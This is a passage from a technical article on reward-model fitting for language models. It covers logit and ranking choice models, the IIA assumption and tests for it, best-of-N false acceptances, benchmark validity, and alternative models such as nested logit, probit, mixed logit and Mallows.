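But a calibration layer that receives only the score can't recover the missing constant. In the earlier outside-option example, annotators preferred A to B by 3 to 1 on both prompts, but they would accept A alone 33% of the time on the first prompt and 95% on the second. A Bradley-Terry fit could give A a score of 0.55 on both. The calibration layer would then assign both the same probability, about 64% if the prompts were equally common. To do better, it would need to take the prompt as input and be trained on judgments of whether responses are acceptable.

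Sun and colleagues also propose asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which they argue can make reward modeling more effective. If these comparisons linked all the prompts, they would leave one undetermined constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt. The developer could then compare scores across prompts, but would still need some judgments of acceptability to set a threshold.

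### A reversed difference harms every use

In the example with two near-duplicates, 60% of annotators preferred A and A′ to B, but the top-choice fit gave B the higher reward. Suppose 80% of the original language model's responses are the kind the majority prefers. The table shows how often users would receive that kind of response after best-of-16 sampling or after training to the optimum above.

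| | Top-choice fit | All-pairs fit | Full-ranking fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A divided by weight of B | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| After training with β = 1 | 75% | 86% | 89% |
| After training with β = 0.1 | 18% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| After best-of-16 | 3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The reversal does little harm under a strong penalty and a great deal under a weak one. The harm is greatest with best-of-16, because 97% of samples of 16 responses contain at least one like B, which the reward model then picks. By contrast, the all-pairs and full-ranking fits give different sizes for the reward difference but lead to almost the same result. A threshold does not protect against a reversal, because a threshold between the two rewards would accept B and reject A.

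### False acceptances in best-of-N

Best-of-N can undermine the zero point even if the fit gets it right on average. Rho and Lee tested this with the outside-option model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google language model, to continue IMDB movie reviews in a positive tone, then had it write two continuations for each of a set of negative review openings.

A sentiment classifier scored every continuation from −1 to 1, and the researchers treated this score as the true reward. Anything above 0 counted as acceptable. To simulate an annotator's choice between two continuations, they added Gumbel noise to both scores and to 0, which stood for rejecting both, and recorded which option came out highest. They fitted the reward model to 10,000 of these choices.

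On new IMDB prompts, Rho and Lee counted a false acceptance whenever the selected response had a fitted reward above 0 but a true reward below 0. There were 104 false acceptances at N = 1 and 210 at N = 32, even though the average true reward rose with N, reaching 0.486. They report 1,000 test prompts, but the counts in their results add up to 2,000, which would put the false acceptance rate at N = 32 at about 10%.

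False acceptances rise because best-of-N picks the highest fitted reward, and a reward can be high by mistake. Suppose 5% of unacceptable responses get a fitted reward above 0, independently of one another, and acceptable responses always score higher than unacceptable ones. The probability of a false acceptance then depends on how often the language model produces something acceptable:

| Share of responses that are acceptable | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 32 |
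|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 58% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | under 0.1% |

New samples for the harder prompt rarely add a good response, and each one is another chance for a mistake. The easier prompt soon yields a good response, which then scores highest. Rho and Lee's mathematical argument covers only hard prompts. The average reward can still rise because most prompts are easier.

Their remedy is to require a higher score as the number of samples grows. They first collected scores from hard prompts, identified by a statistical test on 150 responses to each. If F(x) is the share of these scores at or below x, the threshold τ for N responses solves

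F(τ)^N = F(0)

The left side is the probability that all N responses to a hard prompt score at or below τ. With this threshold, the best of N responses is no more likely to pass than a single response is with a threshold of 0.

In the highlighted version, the system generates 16 responses and stops if the best one scores above 0.599. Otherwise, it generates 16 more and accepts the best of the 32 only if it scores above 0.748. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

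The higher thresholds account for the improvement. When Rho and Lee kept the two batches but fixed the threshold at 0, the system made 225 false acceptances, although it ran 22% faster than ordinary best-of-32. The higher thresholds also reject many good responses. The share of acceptable selections that passed fell from 95.4% to 65.7%, and the system rejected 44% of all its selections, compared with 13% for ordinary best-of-32. The small drop in average reward doesn't reflect this loss of good responses, which would matter greatly for a product that shows users nothing when no response passes.

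Rho and Lee present the method as an answer to the limits of pairwise data, but they don't compare it with a Bradley-Terry model. Their baseline is the same outside-option reward model with a threshold of 0, so the 70% reduction measures the effect of a stricter threshold. The comparison would be more informative if it also included a Bradley-Terry model with a threshold set from a small number of acceptability judgments.

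The simulated annotators follow the fitted model and share one standard of acceptability, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works when people's standards differ. Their choices were also very noisy, and even a continuation with the highest possible score of 1 would beat rejection only 73% of the time. This noise makes the reward model's errors, and hence false acceptances, more likely than with consistent annotators.

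### What held-out pairwise accuracy misses

Developers often report a reward model's accuracy on pairs kept out of training, meaning the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. As with RewardBench, this accuracy doesn't depend on the zero point. It also stays the same if every reward is multiplied by ten, so a reward model can have high accuracy even when its probabilities are far too confident. The average Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs would detect the overconfidence, but it wouldn't detect whether the zero point is meaningless.

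*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which the size of the differences between rewards mattered. One automated judge had high accuracy on a fixed test set but gave nearly the same reward to all four responses in each of eight groups the researchers inspected. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so these rewards provided little training signal. Training with a smaller judge, whose rewards varied more, produced the best language model in the comparison.

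Good predictions for pairs also don't guarantee good predictions for longer lists. In the near-duplicate example, the all-pairs fit matches every pairwise percentage exactly, yet it predicts that annotators choose B from the three responses 25% of the time, but they choose it 40% of the time. The top-choice fit gets the 40% right but predicts that only 43% prefer A to B, when 60% do. Testing either fit only on the kind of data used to train it would not reveal these errors.

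A model is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of, say, 30% happen 30% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that a model calibrated on full rankings is also calibrated on pairs and on top choices. However, calibration on pairs doesn't imply calibration on top choices, or vice versa, and neither guarantees calibration on full rankings. The paper also reports a similar gap in real ranking data, where a method that predicted each pair separately was well calibrated on pairs but became poorly calibrated when the researchers converted its predictions into Plackett-Luce weights.

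The way a developer makes the test pairs can also hide a reversal. Suppose the developer pairs the winner of each held-out list with the responses it beat. In the near-duplicate example, 100 lists would give 140 pairs that compare B with A or A′, and B would win 80 of them. A reward model that wrongly puts B first would get 57% of these pairs right, while one with the correct order would get only 43%. On separately collected pairs, the wrong model would get 40% right and the correct one 60%. Xu and colleagues tested on pairs collected separately, so they could detect the reversal in their experiment.

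Accuracy averaged over all pairs may also miss errors among the highest scores, where best-of-N makes its selections. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses whose score is higher than a fraction u of the scores for the same prompt. Gui and colleagues start from the formula

average quality of the best of N = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

As N grows, the factor N·u^(N−1) puts nearly all the weight close to u = 1. At N = 64, half of the selected responses come from about the top 1% of scores. Increasing N can make results worse only if Q falls over some range of u, meaning that higher-scoring responses in that range are worse on average.

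Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average. All six involved the same set of programming problems. Choosing the response that Starling-7B scored highest solved 16.5 percentage points fewer of these problems than choosing one at random.

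Average accuracy is still useful despite these results. It was about as good as a measure based only on the top scores at predicting where a limit on N would help. But the top-score measure also indicates the values of N at which the trouble starts.

### Benchmarks with more than two responses

The original RewardBench uses pairs of responses. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly tests whether reward models can identify the one correct response among four. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The highest score reported in the paper is 84.1%, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

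Part of that drop would occur even with equally hard prompts. Guessing is right 25% of the time with four responses, compared with 50% with two, and a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would find the best of four 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Scores are comparable only when researchers use the same format. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports results on RewardBench 2 after splitting each set of four into three pairs, which raises the guessing rate back to 50%.

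The score in one category, Ties, also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. Its prompts have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) explains that 60% of the score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. The other 40% depends on whether the gap between the worst correct answer and the best incorrect one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This penalizes a reward model for giving red and green very different rewards. But adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so even this category doesn't test the zero point or the scale.

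Thies and colleagues tested the scale of reward models' scores by converting the four scores for each RewardBench 2 prompt into multinomial logit probabilities. Models with more accurate probabilities also tended to pick the correct response more often, but the match was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Each prompt has a single correct response, so the test measures how well the probabilities predict correctness, which may differ from how well they describe disagreement between people.

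The benchmark as a whole has the same limitation. Malik and colleagues chose questions with right and wrong answers because preferences are subjective. That makes the labels more reliable, but the Bradley-Terry and multinomial logit fits disagree most when annotators want different things. A reward model that reverses a majority preference about style could still score well on the benchmark.

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents two benchmarks built from human preferences, one for questions about images and one for questions about videos. For images, annotators ranked the responses of eight models to each of 240 prompts, and the test uses four of the eight. The video benchmark has 495 questions and draws on about 94,000 pairwise judgments. To get consistent rankings, the researchers removed cycles from these judgments, deleting 22% of the links between responses.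 Some cycles are mistakes, but others may come from different types of annotators having different preferences. Removing them makes the benchmark a weaker test of how a reward model handles such disagreement.

Yang and colleagues also compared losses. Across six benchmarks, average accuracy was 64.8% for a top-choice fit and 63.8% for a full-ranking fit. A Bradley-Terry model scored only 54.0%, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because that model processed each response separately while the other two processed all the responses together. With a different base model, the gap shrank to 65.1% against 63.0% for Bradley-Terry, which did better on three of the four pairwise benchmarks.

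### How well the scores predict results

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. This close match is plausible because both the benchmark and best-of-16 depend on how a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, and most of the tasks have correct answers.

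The link with training results was much weaker. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because their base model came from a different family than the language model's, or because they had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the training recipe of a top reward model instead of the model itself.

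An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reported an even worse match. Among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

Results from 2026 vary with the subject and the measure:

- For counseling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results, compared with 0.70 for its own specialized benchmark. With so few reward models, that gap could easily be chance. The researchers also judged quality by similarity to a reference answer, which could penalize a good but unusual reply.
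- For responses tailored to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO. The two benchmarks it compares itself with did worse.
- For reward models that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and results after training. All the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, though, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

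A benchmark can also mislead developers. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers checked which of a language model's outputs were correct, then retrained a reward model on those outputs. The reward model became better at selecting image captions but scored worse on the benchmark. They recommend testing how well a reward model picks the best of the samples it will have to choose from in use.

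## How to test the logit assumption, and what to fit if it fails

Pairwise comparisons can show that no single set of weights fits everyone's choices, but they can't test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because a pair has no third response that could affect the odds. With longer lists, a developer can test IIA in several ways. If it fails, the developer can use a model that drops the assumption, though each such model fixes only certain failures and is harder to fit. So far, experiments have not shown that fitting whole lists instead of pairs reliably improves the trained system.

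### Predicting longer lists from pairs

The most direct test compares pairs with longer lists of the same responses:

1. Randomly assign annotators to two groups. Show one group pairs and the other group longer lists.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs.
3. Put the fitted weights into the multinomial logit formula to predict how often annotators will choose each response from the longer lists.
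4. Compare the predictions with the actual choices.

In the example with two near-duplicates, the weights fitted to pairs predict that 25% of annotators will choose B from all three, but 40% do. About 160 pairs comparing A with B and 160 lists of all three would give an 80% chance of detecting that the odds of A over B differ between pairs and lists.

A mismatch could also mean that people judge long lists less carefully. The developer can allow for this by multiplying all the fitted rewards by the single number that makes them best match the lists. If a number between 0 and 1 removes the mismatch, extra noise is enough to explain it. In the near-duplicate example, only a negative number would give B its 40%, so carelessness can't explain the mismatch.

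Most prompts have too few judgments to test individually, so a developer can group held-out lists by composition, for example by how many near-duplicates they contain, and check the reward model's predictions within each group.

### Refitting after removing a response

Economists usually have only choices from lists, with no separate pairs. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1984, devised a test for such data. The researcher fits the multinomial logit to all the choices, then removes one option, discards the people who chose it, and fits the model again. Under IIA, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

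T = (θ₂ − θ₁)ᵀ (V₂ − V₁)⁻¹ (θ₂ − θ₁)

where θ₁ holds the estimates from the full lists, θ₂ holds the same estimates from the shortened lists, and V₁ and V₂ are their covariance matrices. If the model is right, T follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are estimates to compare.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. When they removed the households without a dryer, the estimated effect of operating cost almost tripled. T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, above the 16.8 needed to reject the model at the 1% level. "No dryer" works like an outside option, so a developer could run the same test on preference data by removing the "neither" answers.

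A rejection doesn't prove that IIA is false, because leaving out an important explanatory variable can also make the estimates change. Hausman and McFadden stress that they test IIA jointly with the choice of explanatory variables.

The test also can't work on a single list if each response has its own freely fitted reward. The top-choice fit then matches the observed shares exactly, so removing a response leaves the fitted odds between the others unchanged, even when IIA is false. The data must include several overlapping lists, or the rewards must depend on shared features such as length.

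Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, point out another weakness: the researcher has to choose which option to remove. Trying several removals makes a false alarm more likely. In their simulations, this test gave the wrong rate of false alarms even in fairly large samples. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, quotes Cheng and Long as calling tests of this kind "unsatisfactory for applied work".

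Fok and Paap's alternative test uses every pair of options. IIA implies that, among people who chose either A or B from a longer list, the choice between them follows Bradley-Terry with the same rewards. The prediction errors for each pair should therefore average zero and be unrelated to the features of the options. With enough pairs, there are more conditions than unknowns, and the test measures how far the best-fitting rewards are from satisfying them all. In simulations with four options and 400 to 10,000 choices, the test had the right rate of false alarms and was generally the best at detecting five kinds of violation.

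These tests assume a model with a modest number of estimated parameters, but a reward model may have billions. One practical version would keep the network's representation fixed and test the effects of a few features. Another would train several reward models on each version of the data and check whether their scores differ more between versions than between training runs on the same version.

### Are the lower ranks noisier?

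Full rankings allow a different test. Under Plackett-Luce, the choice of second place depends on the same rewards as the choice of first place, so a developer can fit each stage separately and compare the results. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, also used a model in which the rewards keep their proportions but the noise can change from stage to stage:

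P(i is picked at stage m) = w(i)^(σ_m) / (sum of w(j)^(σ_m) over the responses still available)

The first stage has σ₁ = 1. If σ is 0.5 at a later stage, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, as if the annotator were judging with twice as much noise.

Studies going back to Chapman and Staelin in 1982 have found that estimates change as researchers include lower ranks, often shrinking steadily toward zero. The usual explanation is that ranking many items is tiring and people care less about the order of those they dislike. If so, the bottom of an InstructGPT-style ranking of nine responses should get less weight than the top.

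However, Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, showed that the same pattern can appear when people rank every item equally carefully. In one example, three options have true rewards of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the noise is normal instead of Gumbel, with the same variance. Each person draws the noise once and ranks the options by reward plus noise. A top-choice fit converges to rewards of 2.33, 1.30 and 0, and a full-ranking fit to 1.97, 0.95 and 0.

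The rewards shrink because people whose favorite isn't the strongest option probably drew low noise for it, so it is also less likely to win the second stage. The odds that someone's favorite is the first option rather than the third are about 10 to 1. Among people whose favorite is the second option, the odds that they rank the first above the third are only about 4.7 to 1. With Gumbel noise, the odds would stay the same because of the lack of memory described earlier.

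In simulations with 500 such rankings, the standard test for consistency between ranks rejected consistency 78% of the time, although the simulated people had not become less careful. The estimated σ₂ averaged 0.67. With five options, σ fell from 0.82 at the second stage to 0.63 at the fourth, which could easily be mistaken for growing fatigue. Yan and Yoo therefore recommend treating the comparison of ranks as a test of IIA, not of whether people rank reliably.

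A developer could tell the two explanations apart by having annotators compare some pairs separately. If annotators rank by their totals, the share of rankings that put A above B equals the share who prefer A when they see only those two, whatever the noise distribution. If they are careless about the lower places, the share in the rankings should be closer to 50% than the share in the separate comparisons. The pairs should mostly be responses that usually rank low. This test assumes that people would judge a pair the same way outside the list.

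Some violations reverse the order of two responses between stages, which a difference in noise alone, such as from fatigue, can't explain. In the near-duplicate example, the odds of A over B are 0.75 at the first stage, so B is favored, but at the second stage A always beats B. This is also a reason not to discard lower ranks just because they seem noisy. Keeping only the first choice would bring back the reversal that the lower ranks correct.

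### Which datasets can support these tests

| Test | Data required | Data of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Predict lists from pairs | The same responses in pairs and in longer lists | The simulated choices of Xu and colleagues, from lists of two and four |
| Remove a response | Choices among three or more options, with overlapping lists or shared features | Chatbot Arena votes, with "both are bad" as the third option |
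| Compare upper and lower ranks | Rankings of three or more responses | InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses; the image rankings of Yang and colleagues |

Many preference datasets can't support any of these tests. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used to test ResponseRank, has judgments from 227 crowdworkers, with four annotations per comparison, which makes it useful for studying disagreement. But it has only about two responses per prompt (10,461 responses to 5,323 prompts), so annotators never chose from a longer list.

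Rankings made by sorting a reward model's scores can't test the assumption either, because they contain no information about how people's choices depend on the list of responses. The scores are fixed, so the same response ranks first every time, and removing a third response never changes the order of the other two.

### Nested logit for groups of similar responses

If IIA fails because some responses are alike, the simplest repair is the nested logit. It divides the responses into groups, and the annotator chooses a group and then a response within it. For response i in group g,

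P(i) = ( w(i)^(1/λ) / S_g ) × ( S_g^λ / sum of S_h^λ over all groups h )

where S_g is the sum of w(j)^(1/λ) over the responses in group g. The parameter λ runs from 1, where the noise terms are independent and the formula becomes the multinomial logit, down toward 0, where responses in a group share almost all their noise. Tomlinson and Benson describe a more general version with groups inside groups, in which the annotator makes a multinomial logit choice at each branch of a tree.

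Suppose A and A′ form one group and B is alone. If A and A′ both have weight w and B has weight 1, the odds of choosing the group over B are 2^λ × w. The observed odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With λ = 1, w is 0.75 and B scores higher, as before. As λ approaches 0, w approaches 1.5, which matches the pairwise comparisons.

Any λ fits the top choices from this list equally well, so they don't show which order is right. B has the higher reward only if λ is above about 0.58. To estimate λ, a developer must either also use lists that contain only one of the near-duplicates, or assume that λ is the same for many prompts and estimate it from lists with different compositions.

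The other drawback is that the developer has to define the groups. As with the weighted likelihood discussed earlier, this requires deciding which responses are alike, and a response could belong in one group because of its length and in another because of its conclusion.

### Probit for noise that can be correlated in any pattern

Probit models don't require groups. The noise terms follow a joint normal distribution, and any two can be correlated. For a pair, the formula is

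P(A beats B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2·c_AB) )

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two noise terms and c_AB is their covariance. For near-duplicates, the noise terms are almost identical, so they cancel and the denominator is close to zero. A second copy of a response then adds almost nothing to the chance that one of the copies wins. Probit can also represent responses that people disagree about more than others, through larger standard deviations.

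The drawback is that the model has more unknowns than pairwise comparisons can identify. Three responses have two reward differences and, after fixing the scale, two free quantities in the covariance matrix, which makes four unknowns but only three pairs. With nine responses there are 43 unknowns and 36 pairs. A developer would need longer lists and some way to predict the correlations from the texts, since estimating them separately for every prompt would be impractical.

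Probit also has no simple formula for the probability of choosing one response from a long list. Hausman and McFadden attributed probit's limited use in 1981 to the difficulty of computing these probabilities. Today a computer can approximate them by drawing the noise many times and counting how often each response wins, but training would have to repeat this for every list.

### Mixed logit for annotator types

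If IIA fails because annotators want different things, a mixed logit is a more natural choice. Each annotator type t has its own weights and makes up a share p_t of the population:

P(i) = sum over t of p_t × w_t(i) / (sum of w_t(j) over the list)

Tomlinson and Benson note that this average need not satisfy IIA, even though each type does. In the near-duplicate example, 60% of annotators could belong to a type that almost always chooses A or A′, and the other 40% to a type that almost always chooses B. This mix would reproduce both the 60% who prefer A to B in pairs and the 40% who choose B from all three.

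The model can let preferences vary continuously instead of dividing annotators into separate types. The developer draws many possible sets of preferences, calculates the multinomial logit probabilities for each set, and averages the probabilities. Fok and Paap use a version that adds two noise terms to each option's reward, an independent Gumbel term and a normal term that is correlated between options. This kind of mixed logit can handle similar responses as well as annotator types.

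The limits on identifying types still apply. Even a perfect fit gives each response a separate reward for each type, so the developer has to decide how to combine the types' preferences before using the model for best-of-N or training.

All the models so far assume that a response's reward doesn't depend on the other responses in the list. To represent the compromise effect directly, Tomlinson and Benson consider a context-dependent model, in which each response raises or lowers the rewards of the others. Its choice probabilities are those of a multinomial logit with the adjusted rewards. But because a response's score then depends on the other responses, adding a candidate in best-of-N could change the order of those already there.

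### Mallows models

A Mallows model starts with a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

P(ranking) = φ^d / (sum of φ^d over all possible rankings)

Here d is the distance from the central ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. A common choice for d is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. With φ = 0.5, each additional reversed pair halves the probability.

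Fitting this version by maximum likelihood means finding the central ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments, which is the Kemeny rule mentioned earlier. The rule puts A and A′ above B in the near-duplicate example, and puts A first in the 68/32 example. For nine responses a computer can check all 362,880 orders, but checking every order becomes impossible for long lists.

Another distance, the reverse major index, gives a simple formula for choices. If m responses in a list of K rank above response i in the central ranking,

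P(i is the choice from the list) = φ^m / (1 + φ + … + φ^(K−1))

With φ = 0.5 and a central ranking of A, B, C, annotators choose A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same as in a logit model with weights of 4, 2 and 1. But when they see only two responses, they choose the higher-ranked one with probability 2/3, however far apart the two are in the central ranking. Removing B therefore lowers the odds of A over C from 4 to 2, which violates IIA.

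The model represents only the order of the responses, so it can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. This version also doesn't fix the near-duplicate reversal, because when it is fitted to the top choices from a single list, it ranks responses by how many people chose them, so B still comes first with 40%.

### Training language models on choices and rankings

In *Beyond Pairwise*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Tang and Feng (2025) compared a multinomial logit with this second Mallows model. They trained language models without a separate reward model by extending Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to choices among more than two responses.

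For each of about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, the language model wrote five responses and an existing reward model ranked them. Tang and Feng then trained on the best and worst responses as a pair, on the best of the five, or on the top two in order. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The table gives win percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main model they trained. SimPO is another popular method for training on pairs.

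| Training method | Feedback | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best and worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| SimPO | Best and worst | 38.8 | 44.2 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| Mallows | Best and worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Multinomial logit | Best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Mallows | Best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
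| Multinomial logit | Top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows | Top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | not tested |

Both the choice model and the richer feedback seem to contribute to the higher AlpacaEval 2 scores. Replacing DPO's loss with the Mallows loss on the same pairs added 8.5 percentage points. Keeping the logit but training on the best of five added 7.8. Making both changes added only 11 points, so their gains overlap. Also ranking the second-best response added 1.8 points with Mallows and nothing with the logit.

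These gains look much less secure on the other measures. After adjusting for length, the best Mallows version is less than a point ahead of DPO and behind SimPO, so part of the improvement may come from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the lead over DPO disappears when GPT-5-mini replaces GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

Results for the other two base models were also mixed. With Gemma-2-9B-it, the top-two Mallows version beat DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 2.4 points after the length adjustment. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 against 30.1% for SimPO, but SimPO won on Arena-Hard by 19.3% to 16.9%.

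The comparison with DPO also leaves unclear why the Mallows loss helps, because it changes two things at once. The exact Mallows likelihood jumps whenever two responses swap places, so Tang and Feng replaced the jumps with smooth curves. The resulting loss for a pair has an upper limit, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confidently wrong. A few badly misjudged pairs therefore have less influence under the Mallows loss. The Mallows loss also gives more weight to prompts for which the language model's output is more predictable.

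The experiment can't show which model describes people better, because the responses were ranked by a reward model with fixed scores. It also doesn't show that lower ranks are unreliable, because with lists of five, training on the top one, two, three or four responses gave AlpacaEval 2 scores between 51.1% and 53.0%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The last row of the table is the closest comparison between whole lists and pairs. The model trained on top-two rankings split into pairs scored 9 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than the one trained on the whole rankings with the logit. This gap is far larger than the small efficiency loss that theory predicts for all-pairs fits. Training on the pairs also took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5, which suggests that the model processed the same responses repeatedly and may have overfitted, as InstructGPT's reward model did at first.

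### Other comparisons of lists and pairs

Two other experiments suggest that a list helps mainly when it adds information. ResponseRank, the method by Kaufmann and colleagues that can learn from response times, applies Plackett-Luce to a list of comparisons instead of a list of responses. Each comparison's score is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The list starts with the strongest preferences and ends with a fixed item whose score is 0. With only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

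On MultiPref, ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. It also matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the preference strength annotators reported added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and ranking by response time didn't help. Random rankings gave no benefit on RewardBench 2, so the gain came from the information about annotator agreement rather than the list formula.

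In a robot experiment, Katkuri and colleagues compared fitting whole rankings with fitting the pairs cut from them, which contained the same information. Averaged over three tasks and three list lengths, the robot succeeded 52% of the time with the full-ranking loss and 54% with pairs. Longer lists didn't clearly beat separately judged pairs either, even though each list compared more images. The robot opened a drawer in 89% of tests when the AI model judged four pairs per round, and in 74 to 86% when the model ranked four lists per round and the researchers fitted them whole.

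### Reasons to stay with pairs

Katkuri and colleagues suggest that pairs became standard partly because people may struggle to rank several responses when the differences are subtle. An AI judge can rank a list in one query without getting tired, so this argument is weaker for automated feedback.

Showing annotators only two responses at a time also avoids some effects of list composition, because no third response can split the votes for A or make B look like a compromise. When annotators disagree, the fitted rewards can still depend on which pairs are compared and how often, as in the earlier examples.

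Fitting pairs is simple too, and Fok and Paap found that the resulting estimates were nearly as precise as those from the full multinomial logit. They also found that fitting pairs remained practical with many options, where the full calculation can run into numerical problems. That advantage matters less for lists of four to nine responses, because most of the computation goes into running the network on each response.

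A developer who collects only pairs will never learn whether IIA holds. A reasonable compromise is to collect mostly pairs, but show a random sample of annotators lists of three or four drawn from the same responses. Some of these lists should deliberately include near-duplicates, because violations are most likely and easiest to detect there. If annotators rank the lists in full, the developer can also split the rankings into pairs for training.
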